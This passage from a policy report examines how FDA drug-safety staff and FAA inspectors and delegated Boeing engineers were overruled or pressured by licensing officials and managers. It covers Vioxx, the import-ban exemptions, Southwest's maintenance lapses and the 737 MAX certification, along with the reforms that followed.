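According to the GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), the approval office usually asked safety staff to investigate, often after a company had told it about a possible side effect. The staff searched the FDA's database of reported side effects and sometimes compared how often the problem occurred among users and non-users. They sent a written analysis to the approval office, whose doctors weighed the danger against the drug's benefits. The main safety division completed about 600 of these analyses in the 2004 fiscal year. The approval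 office had requested 71% of them, and the division had initiated only 7%. Licensing officials therefore chose most of what safety staff investigated and also decided how to act on the findings.

The approval office also had far more money and people. In 2005 it had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. More than half of the approval office's money came from fees that drug companies had paid since 1992 in return for faster reviews. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend those fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting.

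There was a sensible reason to let the approval office decide. Its doctors knew the disease and the other treatments, and a dangerous drug may still be the best option for a patient who has no alternative. The FDA's powers were also weak. It could withdraw a drug's approval, but it had no explicit power to order a new warning and could seldom require a new study, so it usually negotiated with the company. Manufacturers had voluntarily withdrawn all ten drugs that left the market for safety reasons since 2000. A fully independent safety office with the same powers would have had to negotiate too.

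### Vioxx

The drug company Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller, to people with arthritis. In November 2000 a Merck trial found five times as many heart attacks among patients on a high dose of Vioxx as among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. About 18 months later, the FDA added information on heart attacks to the Vioxx label, but not in the "Warnings" section.

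David Graham, the safety office's associate director for science, spent nearly three years studying Vioxx's heart risks with the health provider Kaiser Permanente. They used the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took a competing drug, Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, a high dose of Vioxx raised the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death 3.7 times, and a low dose 1.5 times.

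In August 2004 Graham prepared a poster on these results for a conference in France, concluding that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the Senate Finance Committee that managers pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him presenting the poster. He said the director of the approval office suggested in an email that he change them because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. He also said that a senior manager in his own office called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September. Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days after that meeting, when another of its own trials had shown that the drug caused heart problems.

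Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He got this range by applying the risks found in Merck's trials to everyone who had used the drug. His estimate based on his own study was nearly 28,000. He told the senators that the officials who approved a drug also decided whether to act against it afterwards, which he called "an inherent conflict of interest".

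Graham was a party to the dispute, but the email is strong evidence for his account. A manager may reasonably ask a scientist to correct an error or soften an overstatement, but Graham says the director objected because the conclusion went against the agency's policy.

The case less clearly supports separate reporting lines. Graham already had a director outside the approval office, and managers in both offices pressed him. He believed his own managers saw their job as pleasing the approval office. In 2001, the safety office had also reviewed reports of heart problems and decided they did not establish Vioxx as the cause. Such reports are hard to interpret because older people often have both arthritis and heart disease.

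The FDA sent Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the approval office, to speak for it at the same hearing. She stressed the benefits of modern medicines in her opening statement (Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*). She also described new guidance for companies and a five-step plan to strengthen drug safety, as HealthDay reported. When senators raised the idea of an independent safety office, she agreed that it was worth considering, according to the Pink Sheet's *"Independent" Drug Safety Office Is Goal Of Senate Vioxx Investigation*.

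FDA managers made anonymous calls to a group that protects whistleblowers to try to discredit Graham, according to a Washington Post report summarised in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

### How much proof a warning needs

Graham also blamed the Center's standard of evidence, which would be a problem even if nobody had a decision to defend. The Center normally approved a drug only if a trial showed with 95% confidence that it worked, and Graham complained that it demanded the same confidence before accepting that a drug was dangerous.

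Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack in a year, and a drug raises this to 1.5%. If a million people take the drug, 5,000 more will have a heart attack. But in a trial with 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on another treatment, about 15 patients in the first group and 10 in the second would have heart attacks, a difference that chance often produces. Even with 4,000 patients in each group, the trial would show an increased risk with 95% confidence only about half the time. An official who waits for that much certainty will often leave a harmful drug on sale without a warning.

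Graham compared the Center to someone who refuses to carry an umbrella unless the chance of rain is at least 95%. The comparison is loose, because the statistical test measures how surprising the results would be if the drug were harmless, not the probability that it is harmful. But his broader point holds, because approving a useless drug and ignoring a dangerous one have different consequences, so there is no reason to require the same proof for both.

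The approval office's motives are hard to judge from outside. Its doctors had trained on controlled trials and often distrusted studies of patient records, in which users of a drug may differ from non-users in ways that nobody measured. A doctor who rejected Graham's study for that reason would have behaved much like one protecting an earlier decision.

### What surveys and auditors found

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, published a survey of the Center's reviewers in 2003. Of the 401 who responded, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. Two advocacy groups asked staff the same question in 2006, and 41 of the 217 who answered, or nearly 19%, said yes. The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007) gives both results.

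The close match makes it less likely that the first figure was a fluke, although people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond to both surveys. Both surveys counted people, not drugs, so they don't show how many approvals the pressure affected. Most of the reviewers in the first survey worked in the approval office, so that survey is better evidence of pressure on licensing officials to grant a licence than of pressure on safety staff to soften a finding. Among staff with at least five years at the agency, 40% thought the process had become worse at allowing thorough scientific reviews, mainly because they had too little time.

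The GAO looked more directly at the safety office, interviewing current and former officials and tracing the agency's decisions on four drugs between December 2004 and March 2006. The auditors chose drugs with serious safety problems, so the cases don't show how the two offices usually behaved. Several staff told them that the offices agreed most of the time. The auditors did not judge who was right about the science.

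In one of the four cases, safety staff recommended in March 2004 that the painkiller Bextra carry the FDA's strongest warning. They had found that serious skin reactions were 8 to 13 times as common with Bextra as with similar drugs. The approval office disagreed at first, asked for another analysis and accepted the warning about five months later. Bextra left the market in April 2005, partly because of these reactions.

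The approval office also kept safety reviewers from presenting unwelcome findings to the FDA's outside advisers. In 2002 safety staff recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug, because of liver damage. At an advisory committee meeting on the drug in March 2003, the approval office presented its own analysis and did not let the safety staff present theirs. The approval office argued that some of the staff's cases did not meet the definition of liver failure, and senior managers in the safety office agreed that the recommendation was wrong.

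In February 2004 the FDA did not allow another safety reviewer to present his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The approval office considered the finding too preliminary and asked outside experts to reclassify the cases. In October the FDA asked for all antidepressants to carry its strongest warning about the same danger. The heads of the Center and the approval office later told the GAO that restricting him had been a mistake.

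The approval office may have been right about Arava, but it was at least too cautious about antidepressants. In both cases, the advisers could have heard the finding and the objections to it.

Many of the safety office's findings received no reply, and staff described sending their analyses into a "black hole". The office did not keep track of its recommendations, so it could not give the GAO a summary of those it had made in 2004. Without such a record, neither its director nor Congress could tell how often the approval office had ignored it.

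The FDA created two ways to settle disputes, but nobody had used either by February 2006. A new Drug Safety Oversight Board barred members who had worked on a drug from voting on it, but the board could only make recommendations to the head of the Center. Individual employees could appeal under a separate scheme, in which the Center's ombudsman consulted the head about which disputes deserved a formal review. As with the nuclear regulator's programme for dissent, employees had to take their complaint to the managers they disagreed with.

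### An independent centre or joint authority

After the Vioxx hearing, Congress had to decide whether to give the safety office a separate head and powers of its own. Senator Charles Grassley, who had chaired the hearing, introduced a bill in April 2005 for an independent drug safety centre. Graham recalled that an expert panel in the late 1970s had already recommended a separate safety operation with full regulatory powers.

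The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, to examine the whole system. Its committee visited the Center twice, spoke confidentially with more than 30 current employees, and released its report in September 2006. The committee found the relationship between the two offices troubling and the safety office's formal role very small. The office's only regulatory power was to excuse companies from certain rules on reporting side effects. The Center's leaders told the committee that the safety office lacked the skills for a larger role and dismissed the conflict as a squabble.

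Even so, the Institute of Medicine opposed a separate centre. Its committee argued that nobody can judge whether a danger is acceptable without also judging what the drug does for patients, and that two organisations working apart would do this badly. A separate centre would also lose the knowledge of reviewers who have studied a drug for years before approval. The committee proposed putting a member of the safety office on every team that reviewed a new drug, and giving the two offices joint authority over safety action after approval. It added that if its reforms failed, Congress might have no alternative to more drastic changes.

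The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) also addresses the fees. The FDA had promised companies that it would review applications within set times, but had no comparable targets for safety. The committee wanted Congress to add safety targets, since managers tend to prioritize whatever they must report on.

"Joint authority" can mean opposite things, depending on what happens when the offices disagree. Suppose 100 suspected dangers are real and another 100 are false alarms. The approval office would act on 60 of the real dangers and 10 of the false alarms, while the more cautious safety office would act on 90 of the real dangers and 30 of the false alarms. If each office judges independently, the results are as follows.

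| Who can order a warning | Real dangers that lead to a warning | False alarms that lead to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Approval office alone | 60 | 10 |
| Safety office alone | 90 | 30 |
| Both must agree | 54 | 3 |
| Either can act | 96 | 37 |

If both offices must agree, patients receive fewer justified warnings than when the approval office decides alone. If either office can issue a warning on its own, almost every real danger leads to one, but so do many false alarms, which may frighten patients away from useful drugs. In practice the offices talk to each other and the head of the Center can settle their disputes, so the differences would be smaller. The committee's recommendation did not include a rule for disagreements, which left much to that official's judgment.

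### The 2007 law and "equal voice"

Congress amended the drug law in September 2007 without creating an independent centre. It gave the FDA more powers, including the power to require studies of drugs already on sale, as the FDA's *A New Paradigm for Drug Safety* sets out. The new powers addressed a weakness that a new reporting line could not have fixed.

The Center's leaders managed the relationship between the two offices through internal policy. Under an initiative called Safety First, the offices had to work together on every significant new safety issue. The Center also planned an electronic tracking system and a senior safety manager in each office that reviewed new drugs, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The safety managers could bring useful expertise to those offices, but they would work there rather than for the safety office.

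Under the FDA's new principle of "equal voice", safety staff were to take part in a decision as equals of the people who had approved the drug. Citeline's *Separate But Equal* describes the new structure as largely formalizing an existing relationship. In spring 2007, for example, the two offices had argued intensely over how to respond to heart risks from Zelnorm, a bowel drug. Some companies still worried that a stronger safety office would make approvals harder to get.

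An equal say lets safety staff argue their case and should prevent anyone from keeping them out of meetings, as happened in the Arava case, but it doesn't give them power to act if they fail to persuade. The GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) found that the FDA had transferred only one responsibility from the approval office to the safety office, and that one concerned drugs not yet approved. Officials planned to transfer two more that covered drugs already on sale. They blamed the delay on funding, but the GAO rejected this explanation and wanted a deadline, according to a summary beside the Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

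The Center was still reconsidering the arrangement a decade later, in 2018, when its deputy director for operations, Patrizia Cavazzoni, began a "ground up re-evaluation" of how it monitored drugs after approval, according to Citeline's *US FDA Rethinking Post-Market Safety Function*. To find out whether safety staff had gained any real influence, the FDA could publish each of their recommendations with the approval office's response and the time it took. A shorter delay than the five months over Bextra would suggest that they had, unless they had started recommending less.

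### Factory inspectors and the shortage team

Factory inspectors were further removed from the approval office than Graham was, but the Center could still exempt drugs from the import bans that followed their findings. These exemptions grew out of a drug shortage that by 2010 affected more than 200 critical medicines. The FDA's enforcement abroad had contributed to the shortage by temporarily closing some production lines, and Congress blamed the agency.

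Janet Woodcock, then head of the Center, moved a small drug shortage team up to report directly to her deputy. Several former officials told ProPublica that the team joined the discussion whenever compliance staff, who turn inspectors' findings into penalties, wanted to punish a manufacturer. Sometimes the team tried to get other companies to make more of a drug, and sometimes it decided that only an exemption would work. One former member of the compliance staff repeatedly argued for a total ban on a factory and lost, in a dispute over a product that this person would not have taken.

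The largest set of exemptions went to the Indian company Intas. In 2022 inspectors found that workers at one of its plants had destroyed test records, in one case by pouring acid on them. They reported that staff at a second plant routinely manipulated records to hide particles in the company's drugs. The FDA banned imports from both plants in 2023 but granted more than 50 exemptions at the same time. Intas said it had invested millions of dollars in improvements and that outside experts had overseen the exempted drugs.

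Nobody appears to have altered the inspectors' findings, but Peter Baker, the former inspector, said the exemptions had undermined his findings and his colleagues', ProPublica reported. When a ban based on an inspector's report has dozens of exceptions, the inspector may well doubt that the next report is worth the effort.

Woodcock defended the exemptions by arguing that the alternatives could be worse. Without exemptions, she said, the FDA might have had to buy from a "totally unknown manufacturer". A former official involved in the decisions thought the extra testing made a dangerous or useless drug very unlikely. Her defence resembles the Institute of Medicine's argument against a separate safety centre, because both rest on the need for someone to weigh the risk of a doubtful medicine against the harm of having none. Inspectors are poorly placed to do that, since they know the factory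 but not the patients or the other suppliers.

But the agency did little to check whether its judgement was right. It did not routinely test the exempted drugs itself or search its side-effect database for patterns involving them, although the Center had an office specialising in such searches. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, which mentioned about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The drugs may not have caused any of these problems, and some patients reported similar ones with other companies' versions. Woodcock accepted that regular checks of the exempted drugs "would have enhanced our confidence".

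The agency was also secretive. Since 2012 Congress had required the FDA to report each year on how it relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but the agency first mentioned these exemptions in a 2024 footnote. Its website listed the drugs currently exempt from each ban with few other details, and the FDA told ProPublica that it kept no comprehensive list. Woodcock feared publicity would cause "some kind of frenzy". Two former heads of the FDA knew of the practice but took no part in the decisions. One, Margaret Hamburg, said she would have been disturbed to learn how open-ended the practice was.

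### The position in 2026

The FDA went back to the Sun Pharma factory in June 2025 and found nearly the same faults as inspectors had reported 11 years earlier. It kept the ban but continued to let in the exempted drugs, according to ProPublica. The leaders of the Senate's committee on ageing, the Republican Rick Scott and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, then told the FDA commissioner in a letter that the exemptions put Americans' health at risk (ProPublica's *Unacceptable*).

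The FDA reorganised its inspectorate in 2024. By January 2026 an associate commissioner, Elizabeth Miller, led inspections and investigations. A senior head could help inspectors defend their findings inside the agency. But inspectors already worked outside the Center when it granted the exemptions, so this change alone would not stop the Center from granting more.

The agency has also merged five regional import-screening teams into one. The FDA said in January that this had made processing 66% faster and cut staff hours by 20%, while the number of import decisions rose from 58 million in 2024 to 75 million in 2025. It did not publish how many unsafe shipments the new team caught or missed, which would be a better measure of safety.

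In July the FDA proposed a rule to close a loophole that lets some foreign factories hide their part in making raw drug materials for the United States (Hagstrom and Mizell (2026), in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production*). Inspectors cannot visit a factory that the agency doesn't know about, so the rule could help them find more defects. The exemptions are a separate problem, because they went to factories that inspectors had already visited and failed.

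The Senate scheduled a hearing for 24 September on Heidi Overton's nomination as commissioner (Holland & Knight, 2026). Any commissioner could require the Center to bring them every proposed exemption, along with the inspectors' objections. Woodcock had seen no need for this, asking of the commissioners she served under, "what could they do?"

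## US aviation: inspectors overruled by managers, and company engineers acting for the regulator

FDA managers mostly left inspectors' findings intact but excused companies from the consequences. A supervisor at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies and inspects American airlines and aircraft, did much the same for Southwest Airlines in 2007. The FAA also lets manufacturers' engineers approve much of their employers' work on its behalf, so some unwelcome findings may never reach the regulator.

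### The missed crack inspections at Southwest

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that 46 of its aircraft had missed these checks. The next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline.

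He should have made sure that Southwest grounded the aircraft. Instead, he encouraged it to report the lapse through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it a penalty. The aircraft made another 1,451 flights over eight days and carried about 145,000 passengers, according to *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department. Several landed repeatedly at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest later inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five, about one in nine.

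The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest and the FAA office that oversaw it. The supervisor could accept a disclosure and close the case without anyone reviewing his decision. The airline's compliance manager, who handled its disclosures, had worked under the supervisor as an FAA inspector and joined Southwest within two weeks of leaving the agency.

The supervisor also had earlier decisions to defend. Southwest had disclosed similar violations before, and each time the FAA had accepted its promise to fix the cause. Grounding 46 aircraft would have shown that Southwest had not fixed it. The supervisor was not a licensing official in this report's sense, but anyone who approves a company's fix has a similar reason to dislike a finding that the problem has returned.

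Better inspections might have exposed the problem much sooner. FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety directives since 1999 and had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years. One inspector had raised concerns about the airline's compliance in 2003 and began pressing for a wider review in 2006. The FAA started one only after the missed crack inspections became public.

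### What happened to the inspectors who complained

Two FAA inspectors reported that the supervisor had knowingly let the aircraft fly. The agency's internal reviews had confirmed his role by April 2007, but the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. It later proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

After one of the two inspectors raised concerns, someone made an anonymous complaint against him. The FAA removed him from oversight duties for five months while it investigated, and never substantiated the complaint. The FAA only transferred the supervisor to another office. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that FAA managers overseeing Northwest Airlines had similarly given an experienced inspector a desk job after the airline complained about him. They told him none of his safety concerns had merit, although some did. Other inspectors could reasonably have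 concluded that they were safer not raising concerns.

The inspector general wanted the FAA to rotate supervisory inspectors and to set up an independent office, reporting to the head of the agency or the deputy, to investigate employees' safety concerns. The FAA objected that rotation would force families to move and would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone. Instead of an independent office, it offered a new reporting system inside its aviation safety organisation. The inspector general called this response unacceptable because employees would still be taking complaints about managers to those managers' own organisation.

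Employees also took their complaints outside the FAA. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal whistleblowers, received 178 from FAA staff between 2007 and May 2012, 89 of them about aviation safety. This was one of the highest rates per employee in the government. The high rate could mean that the FAA had unusually serious problems or that its staff were unusually willing to report them, but it suggests that many did not trust their managers to respond.

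A 2012 law gave the FAA a separate channel for whistleblowers. The agency's Office of Audit and Evaluation took on the role of an "Aviation Safety Whistleblower Investigation Office" and began reporting to Congress each year (FAA (2014)).

The current law, published on govinfo, calls it the Office of Whistleblower Protection and Aviation Safety Investigations and gives its director considerable protection. The Secretary of Transportation appoints the director for a five-year term. Neither the Secretary nor anyone at the FAA may stop the director from assessing a complaint or reporting on it to Congress, and the director can see any FAA records needed for the assessment. But the director can only recommend action. The head of the FAA must reply in writing within 60 days and may reject the recommendation.

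### The same office, ten years later

Southwest bought 88 used aircraft between 2014 and 2018, most of them from foreign airlines. The FAA had to confirm that they met American standards before they could carry passengers, and it left most of this work to private representatives acting on its behalf. The representatives approved 71 of the aircraft on the day the airline submitted them, although the whole process normally takes three to four weeks per aircraft. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), they had relied on the airline's summaries instead of reading the full maintenance records.

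In 2017 inspectors in the FAA's Southwest office began finding undocumented repairs on the airline's aircraft. In late 2018 the airline made quick overnight visual checks of 32 aircraft and reported no problems. It then reviewed its paperwork and found 360 major repairs it had not known about. By October 2019 it had thoroughly inspected 39 aircraft and found repairs that were undocumented, unverifiable or substandard on 24 of them, so the overnight checks had been poor evidence that the aircraft were sound.

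The new channel had a good test on 24 October 2019, when the inspector general's staff briefed the director of the whistleblower office about the aircraft. Straight after the meeting, the director asked the head of the FAA for immediate action, possibly including suspending the aircraft's certificates. The FAA refused and asked Southwest for more risk assessments, leaving 49 aircraft in service that nobody had shown to meet the standards, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022). By then, Southwest had made more than 150,000 flights with aircraft from this group that did not meet American standards.

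Leaving an aircraft in service can be reasonable if its fault poses little danger, but here the FAA relied on the airline to assess the risk of repairs that the airline had overlooked. The aircraft kept flying even though the warning had gone through the channel straight to the top of the agency, which the two inspectors had struggled to reach in 2007.

The department's report also describes pressure on inspectors between 2018 and 2020. Two recalled that a senior official from headquarters had apologised to Southwest for their office being too "heavy-handed". He had not spoken to the office's staff first. A division manager took over much of the office's work, partly to improve its relationship with the airline, and inspectors began to doubt their authority to enforce the rules.

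Southwest could also influence which FAA official judged a case. One programme encourages pilots to report their errors by offering them some protection from enforcement. A joint committee of FAA, airline and union representatives decided which errors to accept into it. One former member said two or three FAA staff usually faced nine or ten people from the airline. When a case was difficult, other members sometimes delayed it until a more lenient FAA representative was available. In one accepted case, a wingtip had struck the ground during an attempted landing.

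The inspectors' other dispute with their managers, over Southwest's weight and balance data, ended better. The airline often gave pilots wrong figures, with more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds between March 2018 and July 2019. The FAA let it report only errors above 1,500 pounds, a threshold based on Southwest's own analysis. In 2020 the agency proposed a $3.92 million penalty, then settled for $200,000 and deferred the rest while the airline improved its procedures. The error rate had been below 0.5% since September 2020, according to data the inspector general checked independently. The FAA's leniency prolonged the violations, but its later agreement with the airline seems to have worked.

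The department assigned the whistleblowers' allegations to the FAA's whistleblower office, which substantiated most of them and criticised the agency's senior managers, naming their offices. This is good evidence that its investigators could report embarrassing findings. But they completed their report two years after the Special Counsel referred the case, and by then several of the managers had left. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2022) accepted the findings as reasonable, partly because the FAA had replaced the office's leaders. One whistleblower replied that people still working there continued to give in to Southwest.

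A Senate committee had reached a harsher conclusion in December 2020, describing FAA managers as "in some cases complicit in thwarting the very oversight they are charged with directing" (quoted by Whistleblower Network News).

### How Boeing's engineers act for the FAA

The inspectors who oversaw Southwest were government employees, but in aircraft design the FAA delegates much of its checking to engineers who work for the manufacturer. Other countries do this too, and the FAA has done it for more than 50 years. The FAA has too few specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, and the people who know a system best usually work for the company building it.

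The FAA created the present scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Under it, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of employees who act on the agency's behalf. During the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, members of Boeing's unit were called authorized representatives. Boeing was their only employer, whereas the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies have another employer.

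The manufacturer proposes a design and must show that it complies with the safety rules. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate. It is supposed to keep checks on the most safety-critical and unfamiliar features for its own staff. For a delegated check, a member of the company's unit examines the tests and analysis, then decides whether they show compliance. The FAA reviews a selection of this work, based on risk, and issues the certificate if it is satisfied.

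Boeing employed the representatives who acted for the FAA, and the new scheme greatly reduced the agency's role in approving them individually. A representative who disagreed with a design could raise the problem with colleagues and managers at Boeing, but in several of the cases described below, no rule required the representative to tell the FAA as well. The agency could therefore receive an accurate record of the final decision without learning that its representative had objected.

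The FAA knew about the conflict of interest before the MAX entered service. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, and it found that some employees meant to represent the agency had represented the company instead. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in the unit representing the FAA would not advocate for the company, though Boeing still employed them.

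### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published its report in September 2020. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

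The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as certification went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. Some transfers may have been sensible as the design became more familiar, but the committee agreed with other investigators that the FAA had delegated work it should have kept.

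The committee documented four cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to pass on important information or to protect the FAA's interests:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
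- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff had warned that calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.
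- In 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. A representative accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020, and did not inform the FAA.

The 2016 case is the most relevant to reporting lines because the inspection worked but the finding did not leave the company. More than two years before the first crash, the representative had identified some of the weaknesses that contributed to both crashes. In the 2013 case, the representative apparently did not object at all, so a direct line to the FAA would not have helped unless the representative had wanted to use it.

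Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training for pilots. It had promised Southwest a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required it. Southwest had ordered 200 of the aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement might have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The committee did not show that the representatives acted because of this contract, but their employer stood to lose money if the FAA required the training.

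On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

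### Pressure on engineers, and FAA managers who sided with Boeing

Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

Like the surveys of FDA reviewers, this one cannot show how many decisions the pressure changed, but the second figure gives reason to worry about self-censorship. In the earlier example of 1,000 plants, if inspectors kept quiet about 29% of the serious defects they found, the chance of a defect after a clean report would rise from 2.2% to about 4.6%. Nobody knows what share of serious defects went unreported at Boeing, and an approval given under pressure would have looked normal.

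Even an engineer who did reach the FAA might have been overruled there. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on another airliner, the 787. In each case the specialists thought Boeing's approach was potentially unsafe and broke the rules, though neither fault caused the MAX crashes. A manager may overrule a specialist for good technical reasons, but the committee objected that these managers had acted to support Boeing's business interests.

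Many FAA employees shared this view of their leaders. A contractor surveyed the agency's aviation safety staff for a draft report dated February 2020. Of the respondents, 49% believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why colleagues did not report them. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The survey took place after both crashes, when staff had many reasons to be critical, so it is probably better evidence of their distrust than of the original pressure.

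The FAA could point in its defence to the safety record of US airlines, which had only one passenger death in an accident between 2010 and 2018 while carrying hundreds of millions of people a year. Delegation was common throughout that period, so it did not make flying dangerous in general. But better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to the record, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

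### The 2020 reforms and the pressure that continued

Congress changed the rules for delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers still choose and pay the members of their units, but the FAA must approve each new member. A company may not forbid unit members to talk to the agency. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a member's work for the FAA can face a civil penalty.

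| Question | During the 737 MAX's certification | After the 2020 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs and pays the engineer? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who appoints the engineer? | The manufacturer, with a reduced role for the FAA | The manufacturer selects and the FAA approves |
| Where can a disagreement go? | Usually to managers at the manufacturer | To those managers or directly to the FAA |
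| What if a supervisor interferes? | The FAA could pursue the company | The FAA can also penalise the supervisor |

The right to contact the FAA addresses the main weakness in the 2016 MCAS case. FAA approval could keep out an unqualified engineer, but it would do less to protect a good one whose manager later became hostile, because that engineer's salary and promotion would still depend on Boeing.

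An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation. But it warned that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. The DOT's inspector general had already found in 2021 that Boeing's process and structure did not ensure that the unit's staff were independent enough, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

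In September 2025 the FAA alleged that the pressure had continued. It said a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed one of the unit's members to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA (2025) proposed fines totalling $3,139,319 for this and other alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of quality control faults at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had 30 days to respond.

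The case shows that the new law had not ended the pressure. It is still more encouraging than the 2016 case, because the FAA found out and took action. The agency did not disclose whether the member gave in or who reported the incident. If the member refused and used the direct line to the FAA, the reform worked as Congress intended. If inspectors came across the incident while investigating something else, other cases may have gone unnoticed.

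The size of the fine doesn't show how seriously the FAA took the interference, because the fine covered many violations and the agency said it had used its maximum legal authority. The FAA could help show whether the reform is working by publishing how many times unit members contact it about a disagreement each year and what happens to those members' pay and jobs afterwards. Very few contacts could mean that managers had stopped applying pressure or that members were afraid to report it, and a new survey with the 2016 questions would help to show which.

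In 2024, Congress strengthened whistleblower protections again by letting the FAA fine companies that retaliate against employees for reporting safety problems (Whistleblower Network News' *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*). It also ordered the DOT's inspector general to review the FAA's whistleblower office by May 2026 and every five years after that. As of 2026, though, the law still doesn't let the whistleblower office order the FAA to act, and manufacturers still employ the engineers who check their designs for the FAA.

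### Investigators outside the department

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It does not issue aircraft certificates or airline licences, so it has no such decisions to defend. It began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress removed it from the department under a 1974 law that took effect in 1975. The board had to judge the department's agencies, and Congress reasoned that the board could not do this properly unless it was completely separate from them.

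The NTSB has repeatedly criticised the FAA as well as the manufacturer. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, the NTSB blamed Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the weakness during certification. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight with 177 people on board. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB found that lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight had contributed, as had ineffective FAA inspections and audits. An FAA inspector who reached the same conclusion would have been criticising colleagues, and perhaps a manager.

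The joint committee at Southwest accepted and closed a report about an aircraft that overran the runway at Burbank, California, without listening to the cockpit recording. The NTSB listened to the recording and found the first officer's conduct "highly unprofessional".

But the NTSB cannot ground an aircraft, change a rule or withdraw a certificate. It issues recommendations, and the U.S. Code (2011) provides for the Secretary of Transportation to respond to those addressed to the department. The FAA may decline them. This limit helps protect the board's credibility, since it never has to defend a rule it wrote or a licence it granted, but it leaves the final decision with officials who may have to admit a mistake.

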